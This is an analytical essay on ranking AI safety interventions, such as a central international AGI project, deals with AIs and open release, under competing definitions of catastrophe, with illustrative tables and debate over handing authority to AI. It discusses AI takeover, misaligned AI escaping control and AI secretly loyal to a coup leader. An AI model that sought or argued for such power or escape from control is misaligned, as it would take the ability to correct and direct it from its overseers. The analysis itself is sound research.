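# Ranking AI safety interventions under uncertainty about which catastrophe definition is correct

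## How the definition of catastrophe can reverse the value of an AI safety intervention

An AI safety intervention is a policy, project or research programme meant to make advanced AI go better. Governments, companies and charitable funders cannot back every intervention, and they often compare them by how much each would lower the probability of a catastrophe. But people who work on AI risk define catastrophe differently. Some mean only human extinction. Others also include futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems, and still others add any future that falls permanently far short of what it could have been. An intervention can be good under one of these definitions and harmful under another.

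### One project, two dangers

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a detailed proposal for a single, internationally controlled project to build advanced AI. It comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Under the plan, a small group of democracies would fund the project and ban the training of frontier models anywhere else. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

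A developer with a monopoly on AI has less reason to skimp on safety than developers who are racing each other. It can slow down, or pause for some months, when capabilities are rising fastest, and use the time to work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage makes a similar case for a pooled "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. If the project's lead is large enough, a small competitor cannot catch up even by ignoring safety.

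The monopoly also gives a few people great power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. The project's board decides whose instructions the AI follows. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, the project may become powerful enough to dominate every other actor, and whoever controls the board would decide how to use that power. Shared control by several governments makes autocracy less likely, since the others can oppose a member that turns authoritarian, but it does not remove the danger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons why a coup would be easier if Western efforts merged into a single project: no competitor would have comparable systems, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice that someone had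 trained the AI to be secretly loyal to them. In the extreme case, a small group could seize permanent control.

Some of the people building AI share both worries. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's statement of its plans, Altman and Pachocki (2026) call for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. They also warn against a future in which a few institutions hold most of the capability.

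### Three definitions and a change of sign

Suppose an AI safety project would make extinction less likely but permanent rule by a few people more likely. The definition of catastrophe determines whether the second effect counts against the project.

Under the *extinction definition*, only human extinction counts as a catastrophe, so a permanent dictatorship over billions of people does not qualify, however bad it is.

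The *disempowerment definition* counts extinction and also any future in which humanity permanently loses control to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loss could happen gradually, without an acute disaster to begin it. A human dictatorship does not count, because a few humans remain in charge. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence and of the means to restore it, and a dictator's subjects might well fit that description.

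The *curtailed-potential definition* counts any permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had as a catastrophe, whoever is in control. It is close to Toby Ord's idea of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) prefers a definition of this wider sort because one limited to extinction leaves out cases such as permanent totalitarian rule. Under the curtailed-potential definition, a lasting dictatorship is a catastrophe if it would forfeit most of the future's potential value.

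*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state with superintelligence could come to dominate all others, or that the AI could escape control and become the dominant power itself. The disempowerment definition treats these outcomes differently, whereas the curtailed-potential definition depends on how valuable the resulting future is, regardless of who rules.

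Nobody knows which future will come about, so people usually compare interventions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A flood barrier with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 homes has an expected value of 100 homes. The crudest way of scoring futures gives a catastrophe 0 and everything else 1, so the expected value of an intervention is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if someone carries it out.

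That crude scoring is enough to show how the international project can change sign. Say that, compared with no action, the project

- lowers the probability of extinction by *a*,
- lowers the probability that humans survive under permanent AI control by *b*,
- raises the probability of permanent rule by a few people by *c*.

Suppose also that each of these futures would lose most of the value at stake. Under the extinction definition, the probability of catastrophe falls by *a*. Under the disempowerment definition, it falls by *a* + *b*. Under the curtailed-potential definition, it changes by *c* − *a* − *b*, so it rises if *c* is larger than *a* + *b*. In that case there is a *sign reversal*, because the project is better than no action under the first two definitions and worse under the third. If *c* is smaller than *a* + *b*, the project still creates a new danger but is an improvement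 under every definition, by different amounts.

The sign of an intervention's value also depends on what would happen without it. Forethought compares the international project with several alternatives and lists different advantages for each comparison. Compared with regulated private companies, the project means less racing but more concentrated power, which is the pattern above. Compared with a project run by the United States government alone, it constrains any one country more and so lowers the risk of dictatorship, but its extra bureaucracy could produce incompetence that leads to AI takeover. With that baseline, the reversal could run the other way, with the project doing well if catastrophe means curtailed potential and badly if it means extinction.

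Such conflicts arise in alignment research as well as in governance. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users give them, and most people in the field regard it as the central safety measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that work that makes an AI takeover less likely can make a human takeover more likely, because a would-be dictator needs an AGI that follows instructions. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly have this effect, though they call the tradeoff context-dependent and hold that some approaches could avoid it. They regard both outcomes as catastrophic, so they ask how the two risks compare. A reader who counts only extinction, or only loss of control to AI, as a catastrophe would leave most of the misuse risk out of that comparison.

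### Disputes about forecasts and disputes about definitions

Two people can disagree about the value of the international project because they predict different effects. For example, one may think it would intensify the race with China, while the other thinks it would calm it. They may also agree on all its effects and still disagree about its value, because only one of them regards a permanent human dictatorship as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Only this second disagreement is about the definition of catastrophe, and it is what makes the ranking problem distinctive.

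Two people who disagree about an intervention can check whether their dispute is about forecasts by each writing down the probability of each future with the intervention and without it. If their lists differ, they have a forecast dispute, and evidence about AI, institutions or rival states is relevant to it. If the lists match and their verdicts still differ, better forecasting will not resolve their disagreement.

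People who agree about which outcomes are bad can still disagree about whether a safety intervention helps or harms, because their predictions differ. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk will help the climber get higher, which will make the fall worse. They build a parallel argument that AI safety measures do harm if a failure is certain, failures get worse as systems grow more powerful, and safety measures delay the first failure until systems are more powerful. The replies they consider dispute these predictions. Safety might improve faster than danger grows, or people might learn from the first failure or limit the damage.

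Objections to the international project are often of this kind too. The forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* notes that the label covers very different proposals, and argues that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading ones, would do little for safety. Someone who accepts this argument will put *a* and *b* near zero whichever definition of catastrophe they hold.

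Real arguments tend to mix forecasts with judgements about how bad different outcomes are. In its paper on a single Western project, Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably bad on balance, then lists the ways this could be wrong. Most are forecasts about whether governments can secure several projects against theft, whether regulation can restrain racing between companies, and how much China would speed up. Another is that the probability-weighted harm of AI takeover might outweigh that of concentrated power. That comparison depends partly on probability, and Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do. It also depends on how bad one outcome is relative to the other, which empirical research on questions such as Chinese chip supplies cannot settle.

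Common ways of measuring opinion also blur the distinction between extinction and disempowerment. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered one version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A researcher who answered 5% may have been thinking almost wholly of extinction or almost wholly of survival under AI rule. Because the survey doesn't separate the two, it can't provide the probabilities needed to rank interventions under either definition alone. The public argument, meanwhile, is mostly about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger,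 who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. That figure and the survey's 5% are not directly comparable because they refer to different events over different periods.

Forecasters also have to estimate how much the probabilities of extinction and disempowerment differ. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time. A forecaster who accepted that ratio and thought takeover 20% likely (an invented figure) could truthfully report a 5% risk of extinction from takeover and a 20% risk of disempowerment. Quoted separately, the two numbers would seem to come from an optimist and a pessimist. The forum post *Levels of Doom* criticizes the word "doom" for causing this confusion, and notes that an objection to predictions of extinction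 often doesn't weaken the case for expecting disempowerment.

Redwood Research adds that the distinction should rarely affect what people do, because takeover is worth preventing whether it kills everyone 10% or 90% of the time. This seems right for interventions that work by preventing takeover. It does not apply to an intervention that lowers the risk of takeover but raises the risk of human dictatorship, as the international project may do.

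### Why separate rankings do not settle the choice

An adviser could give one ranking per definition, with the project near the top of the extinction list and near the bottom of the curtailed-potential list. That is enough for a reader who is sure which list to use. But a parliament considering a treaty has to choose between ratifying it and not ratifying it, even though its members may hold different definitions and some will be unsure of their own.

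Money is easier to divide than a law, but dividing it is just another option to rank. A funder who splits a budget equally between the project's advocates and its opponents may get very little for either half. Forethought responds to the trade-off by favouring work that helps whether there is one project or several, such as better information security and safeguards against secret loyalties in AI systems. Such work is attractive where it exists, but it doesn't help someone decide how to vote on centralisation itself.

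A person who is unsure which definition is correct can assign each one a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A legislator might have a credence of 0.6 that the extinction definition is the right one to act on and 0.4 that the curtailed-potential definition is. These credences are about which outcomes most deserve avoiding, whereas a forecast probability of extinction is about what will happen. Evidence about AI systems can change the forecast. Moral argument may change the credences, but no test of an AI model can show whether a permanent dictatorship is as bad as the end of humanity.

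Ranking interventions under this sort of uncertainty involves five steps:

1. List the possible futures and give each a score under each definition.
2. Estimate how each option changes the probabilities of those futures compared with no action, and find the options whose sign reverses.
3. Apply a decision rule that turns the conflicting scores into one ranking. Several rules compete, and they can pick different winners.
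4. Ask whether to act now, to learn more first, or to prefer a choice that is easy to undo.
5. Decide which rule to rely on, and check whether the ranking survives reasonable changes to the scores, probabilities and credences.

The analysis can stop at the second step if one option is best under every definition, because the choice then doesn't depend on which definition is correct. There may be no such option even without sign reversals, since two interventions can both be better than no action under every definition while which of the two is better changes with the definition.

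## Turning each definition into a score for possible futures

The first step in ranking interventions is to score the possible futures under each definition. A 0-or-1 score gives 1 to any future that the definition does not count as a catastrophe, called an *acceptable outcome*, and 0 to the rest. But short definitions leave hard cases open, such as whether humanity survives if conscious machines replace it, or whether people have lost control if they voted to give it away.

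### Greaves's four approaches

The philosopher Hilary Greaves sorts definitions of existential catastrophe into four approaches, based on extinction, loss of value, loss of expected value and loss of potential.

The simplest definition is the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two faults with it. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Second, much of what makes human survival valuable might continue if people evolved into another species or if intelligent, sentient machines replaced them. Greaves therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This still leaves out cases such as permanent dictatorship.

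One way to include those cases is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is the amount that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. Nobody can apply this definition with certainty at the time, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may fall after ten years. It also implies that helping a stranger across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it led, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves thinks this is a little strange but may simply be right. Nobody would have had a reason to prevent the act, because the result would have been unforeseeable.

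The expected-value approach asks how much worse an event makes the future look, given the probabilities. Let E(V) be the expected value of the future, C a possible event, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × (E(V) − E(V | X))

where the vertical bar means "given that this happens". The left side is the expected value lost if C happens. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of that loss that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% for α, but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

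Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 and extinction would reduce it to 0. An event is a catastrophe if it brings the expected value below 10 when α is 90%, or below 50 when α is 50%. A coup that reduced the expected value to 30 would be a catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one.

Greaves uses the case *Secret lock-in* to show a problem with the formula. A dictatorship takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent. Only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes that a resistance movement will win. If people discovered the truth, the expected value of the future on their evidence would collapse, so the discovery itself would qualify as an existential catastrophe under the formula. But the takeover had already done the damage. Greaves prefers to ask the causal question of how good the future would be if something made C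 happen while everything C does not cause stayed the same. Learning of the lock-in does not cause it, so the discovery would no longer count as a catastrophe. Another remedy is to use objective chances instead of anyone's evidence, since the chance of recovery was already close to zero before people found out.

An adviser can largely avoid this problem by scoring whole futures instead of single events. The future in *Secret lock-in* contains a permanent dictatorship whether or not anyone discovers it. An auditing project that exposed the lock-in would not change that future's score.

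Most of the literature, including Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, defines existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Greaves considers what "potential" could mean. If it means the best future still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling destroys no potential, though its rise is plainly a catastrophe. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could from now on, permanent dictatorships again don't count as catastrophes, because they involve people not acting well. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, which makes defining catastrophe by lost potential equivalent to defining it by lost expected value. Suppose the future is worth 5 if the dictatorship lasts and the full 100 if it falls. The expected value is then 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95, which counts as a catastrophe at either threshold.

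Disempowerment is not one of the four approaches. Like extinction, it is mainly a description of what happens, though people may interpret "control" differently. The curtailed-potential definition requires a judgement of how good each future is. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, draws a similar contrast between a definition based on the human species, which has objective criteria, and one based on desirable development, which is normative. People with different values can agree on which futures fit a descriptive definition, even if they disagree about how bad those futures are. If the definition is evaluative, they can disagree about which futures are catastrophes while agreeing that any catastrophe would be terrible.

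### AI successors and the size of the loss

Suppose a misaligned AI kills everyone and then spreads through the galaxy. This future scores 0 under the definition of extinction as the end of humanity. Under Greaves's amended definition, the score depends on whether the AI systems are sentient. Under the curtailed-potential definition, it depends on the value of what they build. Greaves notes that even AI that isn't sentient might create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

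The idea that successors could count as survival already appears in LessWrong's *Existential risk*. It quotes a definition under which replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Some people go further and welcome being replaced. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an essay that calls humans a "bootloader" for the machines that will follow them, after the small program that starts a computer. Teslo says this view does not seem common.

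An adviser using the curtailed-potential definition also has to decide how large a loss is drastic. In a passage that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He says that humanity must lose most of its potential, which suggests a threshold near 50%, but also that "very little remains" afterwards, which suggests one nearer 90%.

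The benchmark used to measure a loss matters as much as the percentage lost. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100, but the expected value today is only 20 because people will probably waste most of their opportunities. A future worth 15 falls 85% short of the best achievable future but only 25% short of the expected value, so it is a catastrophe by the first benchmark and an ordinary disappointment by the second.

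Greaves's formula also depends on premature extinction being enormously bad, and people with some moral views would disagree. A person who sees no value in creating more happy people may think extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. Someone who gives great weight to suffering may expect the future to contain more bad than good. If extinction would destroy almost no value, the right side of the formula is close to zero, and even a small setback qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says people with such views would need a different benchmark.

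### Is a voluntary handover a catastrophe?

In November 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about whether humanity should ever deliberately give control to AI. Teslo's essay from early that month describes "handover" as a future in which humanity cedes control to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that permanent disempowerment under a hopefully benevolent AI was not their preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. The disempowerment definition gives 0 to both permanent disempowerment and everyone dying, so a 0-or-1 score under that definition cannot represent this preference.

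Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the belief that AI will displace people as the driving force in society a "silent consensus" (Ball, *The Silent Consensus*, 2026). According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Someone can therefore share this belief and still regard the outcome as a catastrophe.

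Other people think a handover could be right. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken against the idea. Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning safety-critical decisions over to AI, though Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

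Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. But Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can still reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

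To score these futures, an adviser has to know what people hand over and whether they can take it back. Letting AI drive cars is not disempowerment, and neither is letting it run a welfare system as long as people can dismiss it. But the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that finance, politics and science will become too complicated for anyone to understand. People who can't tell what a system is doing may keep the legal right to switch it off but never be able to use that right well.

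An irrevocable handover of control to AI systems is harder to classify. Read literally, the disempowerment definition counts it as a catastrophe even if everyone alive voted for it, because humanity would have permanently lost control. Later generations would live under the same arrangement without having had a vote, which weakens the objection that giving control away is different from losing it.

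Under the curtailed-potential definition, consent matters only if it affects how valuable the future is. Rule by a benevolent AI that governed better than people do could be an acceptable outcome. But Amodei said that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency. If self-government is a large part of what makes a future good, even a prosperous, well-run society under AI rule could lose most of the value at stake.

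### What makes a definition correct?

A credence in a definition makes sense only if the definition can be right or wrong. That depends on what the dispute is about.

Some disagreements about definitions are only about how to use a word. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that writers often use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably, and proposes that existential risk should mainly mean the risk of human extinction. This convention could be useful or confusing, but it cannot be false. Greaves has some sympathy for people who dislike calling a dictatorship "existential", but replies that they should then find another word for the wider idea, which would still need a definition. Experts can misunderstand each other over such words without noticing. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest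 Words* describes workshops that show economists and climate scientists how differently they think about "risk". People can resolve this kind of dispute by saying what they mean. Giving each convention a credence and averaging the results would be a mistake, because there is no fact about which convention is true.

The uncertainty may instead be moral. A foundation director who knows exactly what each definition means can still be unsure whether a permanent dictatorship is about as bad as extinction. The director can then reasonably assign credences to the definitions and use *expected choiceworthiness*, which is the average of an option's scores under the definitions, weighted by those credences. Applying maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, also requires a view about which outcomes are acceptable. If the director can't assign credences, other rules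 don't require them. One is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the gap between an option's score and the best available score under the same definition. Another is to choose a *robust option*, which does acceptably under every definition considered.

Finally, different people may each be confident of a different definition. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the dominant approach to studying existential risk, which defines such risk as the loss of very large amounts of value. They say this approach rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions (roughly, that one should maximise total wellbeing, that technology should transform humanity, and that the far future matters enormously). They think most people do not share these values.

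If they are right, an official who is 90% confident in the curtailed-potential definition has no obvious authority to impose it on a public that rejects it. Voting and bargaining suit this situation better than averaging one official's credences. The result depends on how many people hold each view, how much power they have and what happens if they fail to agree. Robust options can also help, since each side may accept a policy that was no one's first choice.

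### How wording changes the answers

An adviser who surveys people about these definitions will get answers that depend on the question. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, held an Existential Choices Debate Week. Participants rated how far they agreed that extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive. A footnote defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life.

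Comments in the *Discussion Thread* show how much that footnote affected people's votes. Read literally, it meant that "we" would survive even if an AI killed every human and carried on by itself. One voter therefore counted preventing AI takeover as improving futures in which "we" survive, and voted against prioritising extinction. Another participant thought this voter had misread the scale. A third said that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the statement, ignored it, and agreed fairly strongly. The first and third votes were on opposite sides of the scale, although both voters may have cared about preventing the same event. A fourth person leaned towards disagreeing but would have leaned towards agreeing if the statement had said "existential" instead of "extinction" and "thrive" instead of "survive".

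An organiser then suggested counting a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival and a world taken over by AI without consciousness as extinction. A participant objected that this put a moral judgement into the question, so people with different values could still disagree about what counted as extinction. The comments are from a small, self-selected group and don't measure how common each reading was, but they show that averaging the votes would have combined answers to different questions.

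*The psychology of existential risk* (2019) found something similar in experiments with 2,507 members of the public in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted to prevent human extinction, but did not generally think it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity and allowed recovery. More people thought extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, or when the extinction involved less direct harm. The paper concludes that lay views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about it.

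It is therefore safer to ask people about futures than about labels. An adviser could describe a world in which people live comfortably under an AI government they can never remove, and ask them how it compares with extinction and with a free society. The answers would still depend on the details of the description, but the adviser would know what people were comparing.

### A running example with four futures

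The following example has four possible futures. All its numbers are illustrative: they keep the arithmetic simple and are not forecasts.

- **Extinction:** humanity dies out early and leaves no successors of comparable value.
- **Permanent AI rule:** people survive, but AI systems hold power for good and most of the future's potential value is lost. It makes no difference whether the AI seized power or people gave it away.
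- **Closed human regime:** a small group of people rules permanently, and most of the future's potential value is lost.
- **Open future:** humanity survives, keeps control of AI and can still achieve most of what the future could hold.

The table gives the probability of each future if nobody carries out any of the interventions under consideration, and its score under each definition.

| Future | Probability with no action | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Curtailed-potential definition |
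|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent AI rule | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed human regime | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open future | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chance of an acceptable outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the futures that score 1. For the same forecast, it is 90% under the extinction definition, 70% under the disempowerment definition and 60% under the curtailed-potential definition.

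In this example, each stricter definition rejects everything the looser ones reject plus one more future, because permanent AI rule always wastes most of the future's value. Suppose instead that 5 of the 20 percentage points for permanent AI rule were for benevolent rule that achieved most of that value. The curtailed-potential definition would accept this outcome, raising the chance of an acceptable future to 65%. The disempowerment definition would still reject it, so the chance under that definition would stay at 70%. Someone who expects benevolent AI rule should therefore list it as a separate, fifth future.

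A 0-or-1 scale also gives every catastrophe the same score, so it can't represent the view that some kinds of survival are worse than extinction. An adviser who holds that view, or who thinks comfortable AI rule is much better than extinction, needs a scale with more than two values.

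## Finding the interventions that change sign

An intervention makes some futures more likely and others less likely. Once every future has a score under each definition, an adviser can find the sign reversals with arithmetic alone. The adviser writes down one set of forecasts for each option, scores it under every definition, subtracts the score for no action, and looks for options whose results are positive under one definition and negative under another.

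The forecasts must stay fixed while the definition changes. This is easy to get wrong, because people's probabilities often have a definition built into them. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), one forum user put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct this century at well below 1%, because AI systems that killed everyone would themselves survive. The philosopher Will MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for an event this century after which intelligent life would never return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, said about 90% without one. Colbourn is more pessimistic about AI, but also thinks that AI successors probably wouldn't count as life or matter morally.

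If an adviser copied the first user's figure into a table whose other rows all describe futures where humans survive, the table would leave out a future in which AI kills everyone and continues to exist. Forecasters, like survey designers, should therefore describe each future fully before applying the definitions.

### The five options and their gains

The running example has five options. As before, all the numbers are illustrative.

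The *Central project* is a single international AI project like the one Forethought proposes. It reduces racing but concentrates power. *Deals with AIs* offers advanced AI systems something they want, such as resources or legal protection, if they do not attack people. This makes a deadly conflict less likely but leaves AI systems with power that people may never get back. *Open release* publishes the most capable models for anyone to run and modify. This makes a monopoly on power harder to build but helps people who want to build weapons. *Transparency work* gets developers to disclose what their systems can do and lets outsiders check. *No action* means doing none of these.

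The next table shows how much each option changes the probability of each future, in percentage points, compared with no action. Each row adds up to zero because an option can only move probability from some futures to others.

| Option | Extinction | Permanent AI rule | Closed human regime | Open future |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Central project | −4 | −6 | +16 | −6 |
| Deals with AIs | −5 | +8 | −1 | −2 |
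| Open release | +2 | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Transparency work | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no action, the probabilities of the four futures are 10%, 20%, 10% and 60%. The Central project changes them to 6%, 14%, 26% and 54%. Under the extinction definition, the chance of an acceptable outcome rises from 90% to 94%, a gain of 4 points. Under the disempowerment definition it rises from 70% to 80%, a gain of 10. Under the curtailed-potential definition only the open future is acceptable, so the chance falls from 60% to 54%, a loss of 6. The same calculation for the other options gives these gains in the chance of an acceptable outcome:

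| Option | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Curtailed-potential definition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Central project | +4 | +10 | −6 |
| Deals with AIs | +5 | −3 | −2 |
| Open release | −2 | −1 | +4 |
| Transparency work | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Central project, Deals with AIs and Open release all change sign, meaning each is better than no action under some definitions of catastrophe and worse under others. Deals with AIs is the best option if catastrophe means extinction, the Central project if it means disempowerment, and Open release if it means curtailed potential. Transparency work is never the best option. It is better than no action under all three definitions, though it might not be under a fourth.

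The first table also shows why each reversal happens. Moving from the extinction definition to the disempowerment definition adds one future, permanent AI rule, to the list of catastrophes, so an option's gain falls by however much it raises the probability of that future. Deals with AIs raises it by 8 points, which turns a gain of 5 into a loss of 3. Moving on to the curtailed-potential definition adds the closed human regime. The Central project raises the probability of that regime by 16 points, which turns the project's gain of 10 into a loss of 6. A strong world government that prevented extinction but left people with a much poorer future would reverse in the same way.

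Each reversal has a break-even point. If the Central project's other effects on catastrophes stay the same, it changes sign only if it raises the probability of a closed regime by more than 10 percentage points. Deals with AIs changes sign between the first two definitions only if it raises the probability of AI rule by more than 5 percentage points. These are the forecasts to examine first, because an error in either could remove the reversal.

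### Preventing extinction and preventing vast suffering

Under the three definitions in the example, an intervention that only makes extinction less likely can never be worse than no action. Extinction has the lowest possible score, so moving probability from it to any other future either helps or makes no difference. If some futures are worse than extinction, the same intervention could be worse than no action.

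*Conflicting Effects of Existential Risk Mitigation* examines whether work against extinction alone could do harm. If humanity survives longer, there is more time in which people could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Researchers call the risk of such an outcome an *s-risk*. Pandemic shelters, one of the post's examples of work aimed at extinction, might save the species without improving its future.

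In the post's rough model, the world carries on, goes extinct or enters a state of astronomical suffering in each period, and the last two are permanent. If nobody works on either risk, the chance per period is 20*c* for extinction and *c* for astronomical suffering, where *c* is small. Work on extinction lowers its chance to 10*c*, and work on astronomical suffering lowers its chance to 0.5*c*. Neither changes the chance of the other outcome. The post calls these probabilities fictitious and does not solve the model exactly.

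If the risks stay constant forever, though, part of the answer is simple. The world must eventually end in one of the two permanent states, and the chance that it ends in suffering is that risk's share of the total:

- with no work on either risk, *c* / 21*c*, or about 4.8%
- with work on extinction, *c* / 11*c*, or about 9.1%
- with work on suffering, 0.5*c* / 20.5*c*, or about 2.4%.

Halving the risk of extinction nearly doubles the chance of ending in astronomical suffering, even though the risk of suffering in each period stays the same. The post assumes that astronomical suffering is far worse than a good future is good, so it concludes that suffering dominates the calculation.

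This result depends heavily on the danger never ending. Suppose instead that *c* is 0.1% and that both risks disappear after ten periods. Work to prevent extinction then cuts the chance of extinction from 18.2% to 9.5%, and raises the chance of astronomical suffering only from 0.91% to 0.95%. The chance of escaping both rises by almost 9 percentage points. If we judge the work by the state of the world at the end, it does harm only if astronomical suffering is more than about 200 times as bad as a safe future is good, counting extinction as zero. Some people hold views that strong, but many who worry about suffering do not.

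*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* relays a lottery analogy for the conflict. Merely avoiding extinction is like buying more tickets in a lottery where some outcomes are terrible. Reducing s-risks improves the tickets people already hold, which almost everyone can welcome whether or not they want more tickets.

Whether an intervention changes sign depends on which extinction risk it addresses. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* examines this for moral views that, in practice, mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. It estimates that a pandemic or nuclear war would have about an 80–93% chance of only delaying space settlement, because survivors would probably rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make space settlement, and the suffering that might come with it, perhaps 10–20% more likely. Prevention would also lower s-risk by avoiding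 a damaged recovery with worse politics or values. The post tentatively judges that, on these views, the harm from making settlement more likely outweighs this benefit, but its author is not confident of this.

Misaligned AI is a different case, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would probably settle space itself. It might create huge numbers of suffering minds, for instance as parts of its own software or inside simulations. Successful alignment would prevent both this suffering and extinction, so *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* rates alignment work as probably positive. The main worry is a near miss, where an attempt to make as many happy minds as possible goes slightly wrong and could produce vast numbers of unhappy ones. The post also says that people with downside-focused values should not try to raise extinction risk, and should instead look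 for ways to reduce suffering that are acceptable to people with other values.

A person can doubt the value of preventing extinction without giving suffering any special priority. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that people seem to know little or nothing about whether the long-term future will be good on balance. A strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities, which lowers its priority without making its value negative.

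Changing the decision rule can also reverse an option's sign, even if the definition stays the same. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues for a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and shows that such theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. The tables above use plain expected value throughout because, if both the definition and the decision rule changed, we could not tell which had caused a reversal.

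### If other civilisations would take humanity's place

The value of preventing extinction also depends on what would happen to the rest of the universe without humanity. In 2025 Maxime Riché set out the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which says that little value is lost if humanity never spreads through space, because other civilisations would eventually use most of the same resources and do about as much good with them.

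The model has three outcomes. If humanity's descendants or its AI systems found a spacefaring civilisation that is aligned with good values, the outcome is worth 1. A misaligned spacefaring civilisation is worth 0. If neither arises, other civilisations recover a share *r* of the value that humanity's civilisation would have been expected to produce. Let *S* be the probability that a spacefaring civilisation comes from Earth, and *p* the probability that it is aligned if it exists. The expected value is then

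U = S × p + (1 − S) × C, where C = p × r.

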